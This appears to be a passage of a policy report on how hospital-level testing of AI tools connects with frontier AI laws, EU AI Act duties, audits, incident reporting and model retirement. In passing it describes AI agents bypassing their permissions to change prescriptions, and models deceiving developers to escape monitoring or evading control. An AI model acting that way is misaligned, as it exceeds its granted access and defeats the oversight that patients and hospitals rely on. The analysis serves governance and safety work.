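Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) praises Utah for basing regulation on evidence instead of assumptions. In April 2026, however, the state's medical licensing board urged Utah's AI office to suspend the pilot (Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) calls the pilot a flawed model for regulation. The pilot can reveal how real patients answer the AI's questions, which no test on old records could do, but those patients also bear the risk of any failure. An assurance lab could have reduced that risk by testing the AI on past cases first.

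Anderson now supports sandboxes and a federal bill to create one (Fierce Healthcare, *Health AI leaders split on utility of AI regulatory sandboxes*). In December 2026 he argued that the biggest obstacle for health AI is a lack of proof that the tools work, not policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). Sandboxes can supply only some of that proof, because they attract companies by offering relief from a law that stands in their way, and the vendor of an AI scribe or a sepsis alert can usually sell to hospitals without that relief.

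## How sector testing connects with frontier model governance

When an AI scribe runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models, hospitals and labs may test the scribe, while the model's developer is subject to frontier model governance, which consists of the laws, company policies and outside reviews that apply to such models. These two kinds of oversight cover different failures, and the law does not require much information to be shared between them.

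### What the state laws count as a risk

Three American states have frontier laws with nearly identical definitions. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

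- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition, as does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

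Suppose a scribe built on such a model wrote the wrong dose in thousands of notes and 60 patients died. Even if a court treated the deaths as one incident, they would not meet the definition, because drafting a wrong dose is not one of the three kinds of conduct it covers. A developer could comply with these laws without measuring how often its model gets a dose wrong.

This narrow focus is defensible. Medical regulators and courts already deal with wrong doses, and a hospital is not equipped to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But it means sector tests and frontier risk assessments have almost nothing in common, so passing one is very weak evidence that a model would pass the other.

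Sector testing and frontier model governance overlap most for AI agents, which act on a hospital's systems instead of only drafting text. If an agent in a hospital pharmacy bypasses its permissions and changes a prescription, and a patient is injured, the developer might have to report it. The laws' list of "critical safety incidents" includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. One injured patient is enough, though the laws don't define loss of control. The list also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but that item doesn't cover an agent that hides its actions only from the hospital. Labs that test agents for hospitals should therefore record attempts to bypass permissions as well as clinical errors, because the hospital may be the first to see such attempts.

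### What frontier auditors would examine

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has this requirement. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, and will assess its internal controls, none of which requires looking at clinical notes.

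The Illinois rules on independence are better than those of the testing service that CHAI certified. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. Under CHAI's scheme, a medical school could own part of the testing company, and the vendor decided whether to publish. But the Gujarat experiment corrected two weaknesses that remain in Illinois, where a developer will still choose and pay its own auditor and nobody will routinely repeat the auditor's work.

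*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much broader audits. Auditors would get secure access to a developer's non-public information, and would cover unintended errors and harmful effects on users as well as misuse and theft. False medical information is one of the paper's examples of a failure that developers already need to prevent. Auditors could determine whether a developer's claims about its model's medical reliability are true, which no hospital can check from outside.

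The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and the second involves more access and less reliance on the company's claims. The top two are not yet feasible. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but they cite evidence that outside access works. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

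Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy other developers' models, and they expect sector-specific testing to cover particular high-risk settings. They go too far in arguing that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. If clinicians compare 300 of an AI scribe's notes with the recordings, the error rate they find is credible even if they know nothing about the model. They would need an audit of the model, or at least information from its developer, to judge whether that rate will stay the same.

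### What developers must tell vendors and hospitals

All three state laws require a developer to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. They do not require test results for medicine, law or finance, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish HealthBench scores in their system cards.

The EU's AI Act requires more. *Article 53* requires companies that develop general-purpose models to give businesses that plan to build on them enough information for "a good understanding" of each model's capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and training data. Evaluation results are not on the list, although regulators can ask for them. A vendor of AI medical scribes is therefore clearly entitled to know the number of parameters, but to find out how often the model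 invents a drug dose, it would have to argue that this counts as one of the model's "limitations".

This duty stops at the vendor. The hospital is a deployer, so it depends on what the vendor passes on.

Vendors of "high-risk" systems, which can include AI medical devices, have a stronger claim. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, they and their suppliers must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the suppliers will provide. An amendment of July 2026 also covers a company that turns someone else's general-purpose system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell that company about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing where this is relevant to compliance. A sector lab could use this information to aim its tests at weaknesses the provider already knows about.

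These provisions have two gaps. The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original provider can also avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that made the system high-risk anyway would take on a provider's legal duties without a right to the original provider's documentation.

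The supply chain causes further difficulty because a scribe vendor may rent the model from a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that information should then pass along the existing contracts, from developer to cloud company to vendor, because a vendor cannot sign agreements with suppliers it cannot identify. This is practical, but each extra company can lose or delay a warning. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 gives little detail on what companies further up the chain owe each other.

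Schnurr also recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the vendor concerning the high-risk system. The developer that supplies the cloud company would then owe the scribe vendor nothing under this part of Article 25. Microsoft and Apple supported the project that produced the paper, and Microsoft sells access to other companies' models. Schnurr states that the views are independent, but a narrow duty would suit suppliers like Microsoft.

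Hospitals may not know which model they are using. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes AI Cyber Third Party Guide* warns that healthcare organisations often cannot see all the AI components that reach them through layers of suppliers. A hospital could at least require each vendor to name the underlying model and its version in the purchase contract.

### How a hospital's finding could reach the developer

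If a hospital discovers that its AI scribe sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names, it would normally tell the vendor. The vendor would have to work out whether the fault lies in the speech recognition, its instructions to the model or the model itself. If the model still writes the wrong drug when given a correct written transcript, the model is a likely cause. Other products built on it, including those for pharmacies and insurers, may then have the same fault. The model's developer could fix it for all of them, whereas the vendor can patch only its own scribe.

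The state laws require each developer to publish a way for people to contact it, but they don't require it to reply, fix the fault or warn other customers. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, though a confused drug name would not count as one. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
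|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The European duty is wider, because a single death can count as a serious incident whatever kind of mistake caused it. But under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of AI medical devices use this route only to report breaches of fundamental rights. They report injuries under the EU's separate medical device rules, so the officials who oversee general-purpose models may not see those reports.

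A second European duty could apply to the developer directly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risks" must also report serious incidents. But a developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and Schnurr points out that Article 73 does not oblige model suppliers to help a vendor investigate, so the vendor would have to rely on its written agreement under Article 25. It may badly need the developer's help, because a vendor that accesses the model over the internet typically cannot see the developer's logs.

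Little information about incidents reaches the organisations that use the models, either. The state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and officials will publish only anonymised totals once a year. If a developer reported losing control of the model behind a hospital's AI scribe, none of these laws would require anyone to tell the hospital.

A consortium could make reports to model developers much more effective by pooling its members' findings. Suppose a model confuses two drugs in one note out of 2,000, and 40 hospitals each check 300 notes. Each hospital has a 14% chance of seeing the error and only a 1% chance of seeing it twice, so most would find nothing and a few would find one case and dismiss it as a one-off. Together, the hospitals would check 12,000 notes and should expect about six cases, enough to show the developer a pattern.

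Schnurr similarly suggests an industry database of AI incidents, modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity, with safeguards for trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal "safe harbours" for people who test AI in good faith and follow established good practice. Sector labs would benefit from this protection, because a tester who tries to make a chatbot leak patient records could otherwise face a legal threat from its vendor.

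The fixes that outsiders have obtained so far suggest that it helps to report a fault directly to a company that can fix it. Microsoft could improve Copilot's election answers itself, but a hospital that finds a fault in an AI scribe may be two or three companies away from anyone who can change the model.

### When a developer retires the model beneath a scribe

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same AI scribe, and each checked 300 notes before adopting it. The developer of the underlying model then announces that it will shut the model down in 60 days and recommends a newer one. Using a fixed version protects the hospitals from sudden changes, such as the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but only until that version is shut down.

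The state laws do not require the developer to tell the hospitals or the vendor about a model change. The developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but the laws require nothing when it retires an old one. In the EU, the developer must keep its documentation for vendors up to date. Schnurr recommends that suppliers of high-risk systems also notify vendors of changes unprompted, because a vendor can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of. Whether the hospitals hear about a change in time depends mainly on their contracts with the vendor.

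Sixty days may be too short, because a hospital can take up to two months to evaluate a product, and the vendor first needs time to adapt its instructions to the new model. If the old model becomes unavailable before the evaluation is finished, the hospital has to either use an untested scribe or switch it off.

The retest should compare the two models case by case. Suppose the old model made serious errors in 15 of a hospital's 300 notes, and the new one also makes serious errors in 15, but only five of those notes are the same. The error rate is still 5%, but ten notes that had no serious errors now have them. Doctors who have learned to double-check the old model's weak spots will be checking the wrong places. They may also edit less if the new notes read more smoothly, so the hospital should track how much they edit the drafts in the first weeks.

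If the speech recognition has not changed, the vendor can feed stored transcripts to the new model instead of recording new visits. The vendor still needs to run a smaller test of the whole scribe, because a fix in one place can cause a fault in another, as happened with two of the chatbots in Singapore's pilot.

At ten minutes a note, marking 300 notes takes a clinician 50 hours. If all 200 hospitals repeated their original test after one model change, they would spend 10,000 hours. If instead an assurance lab marked 3,000 shared notes and each hospital checked 30 of its own, the lab would spend 500 hours and the hospitals five hours each, for a total of 1,500. The lab's larger sample would also be far more likely to include rare errors.

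A hospital can detect a large problem by checking 30 of its own notes. If it investigates whenever it finds five or more serious errors, it will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time when the true error rate is still 5%, and miss a jump to 30% about 3% of the time.

None of these laws specifies who pays to check a new model. The developer saves money by no longer running the old model, while the vendor and hospitals pay to check its replacement. The fairest arrangement would be for the vendor to fund the shared test, since it chose the model and can spread the cost over all its customers, and for each hospital to pay for its own five hours. Hospitals could ask for this in their contracts, along with advance notice and a period in which both models are available. A small hospital probably can't negotiate these terms alone, but a consortium could draft a standard clause for all its members.

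If a hospital replaces the model in a high-risk application it runs, and the change counts as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act, the hospital legally becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

Test reports should also expire when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A lab's report on a scribe should state its conditions too, including the model version tested.

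Few deployers seem ready to pay for repeated outside checks. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service. This seems to conflict with CHAI's experience that doctors and nurses cared more about monitoring than about testing before purchase. Both could be true if clinicians want monitoring but expect the vendor or their own hospital to do it. At a workshop that Pratt describes, 46% of 76 respondents considered legislation a promising way to increase demand. Many people at such events work in assurance and would gain from a legal requirement, but the lack of upcoming work at CHAI's first testing service suggests they are right that voluntary demand is low.

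### CHAI's work group on cyber threats

Attackers can also use frontier models to harm hospitals that don't use the models themselves. On 12 August 2026 CHAI announced a work group on this threat, with nearly 100 members from health systems, insurers and industry. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, reports that the group meets every two weeks. It aims to publish a cyber risk assessment tool and playbooks on defensive and offensive security by the end of 2026. Security chiefs from eight health systems sit on the group's leadership council, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *8 health system leaders to craft frontier AI cybersecurity playbooks*.

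CHAI named Anthropic's release of its Mythos and Fable models in spring 2026 as a catalyst. CHAI expects models of this class to shorten attacks from days to minutes and to let criminals steal patient records and hold systems to ransom on a much larger scale. It also expects the models to help defenders find and repair weaknesses.

In this case a consortium recognised a frontier risk and organised its sector within months, but it is preparing guidance rather than testing anything. A hospital can follow a playbook and separate its scanners from the rest of its network without knowing whether the separation works. It would learn more by having a security team use a frontier model to attack a copy of the network. CHAI's members could share the methods and the types of weakness they found without naming the hospitals.

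The guidance will also arrive at least six months after the models that prompted it. In PYMNTS's *Coalition for Health AI Mounts Effort Against Cyberattacks* (2026), CHAI describes it as the sector's first practical, peer-developed guidance on frontier cyber risk. That may be true in a narrow sense, since an earlier guide, announced in June in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), dealt mainly with how hospitals should secure their own use of AI.

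Hospitals had little part in the developers' response. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies responsible for critical software private access to Mythos before any public release so that they could repair flaws. A technology executive at Baptist Health South Florida said that healthcare appeared to be missing from the list of partners, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Hospitals would benefit from fixes to the software they use, but developers also need to hear from hospitals, which know what equipment they cannot easily update and how long a ward can run safely without its records.

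The state laws cover only part of this threat. A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals closely directed a model in an attack on a hospital, the developer might have no duty to report the attack under any of the three laws, even if patients died.

### False reassurance and shifted responsibility

Sector testing and frontier oversight complement each other because they catch different failures. A hospital can find a wrong dose by reviewing notes, and a developer can test whether a model helps with weapons, but neither check will find the other problem.

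The same difference could falsely reassure buyers. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass audits, and companies that build on their models, to use this as a selling point. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its scribe runs on an audited model, and a busy hospital might infer that the scribe's notes are accurate. We lack direct evidence that buyers make this mistake, but it is plausible because many Californian hospitals relied on vendors' assurances about bias. Auditors could easily reduce the risk by stating on the first page of each report that they did not test the model for medical use.

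Sector tests can also mislead. A lab may pass an AI agent because its answers are accurate, without checking whether it stays within its permissions. As hospitals give agents more control over their systems, skipping that check will matter more than it does for an AI scribe whose drafts a doctor must sign.

The other worry, that responsibility will shift to deployers, has more support because parts of it are already in the rules. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes draft European guidance under which a deployer would take on the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider after a serious incident, for example because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. This is reasonable for the first notice, since somebody has to report the incident. It is much less reasonable for the investigation, because a deployer such as a hospital can't examine the model and may not have the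 logs.

In the United States, the final HTI-5 rule shifts work to hospitals by ending the disclosure duty for predictive tools. New York's law is weaker evidence of such a shift. It preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused a harm, but that clause applies only to catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, and the law leaves other legal duties and remedies intact. The frontier AI laws also offer little help to injured patients. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general.

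Hospitals should be responsible for some of this work. They choose the product, know their patients and decide how closely doctors review the drafts. They can test those things locally without excusing the developer, as long as the developer remains responsible for what only it can see or change, such as known failure modes and the timing of updates. Europe's opt-out lets original providers avoid that responsibility. Schnurr sensibly proposes that a disclaimer should not excuse a model supplier that had a contract for a high-risk system and had marketed its model for such uses. Applying the same rule to original providers would stop a company from advertising a chatbot to hospitals while using its terms of service to avoid telling them how it fails.
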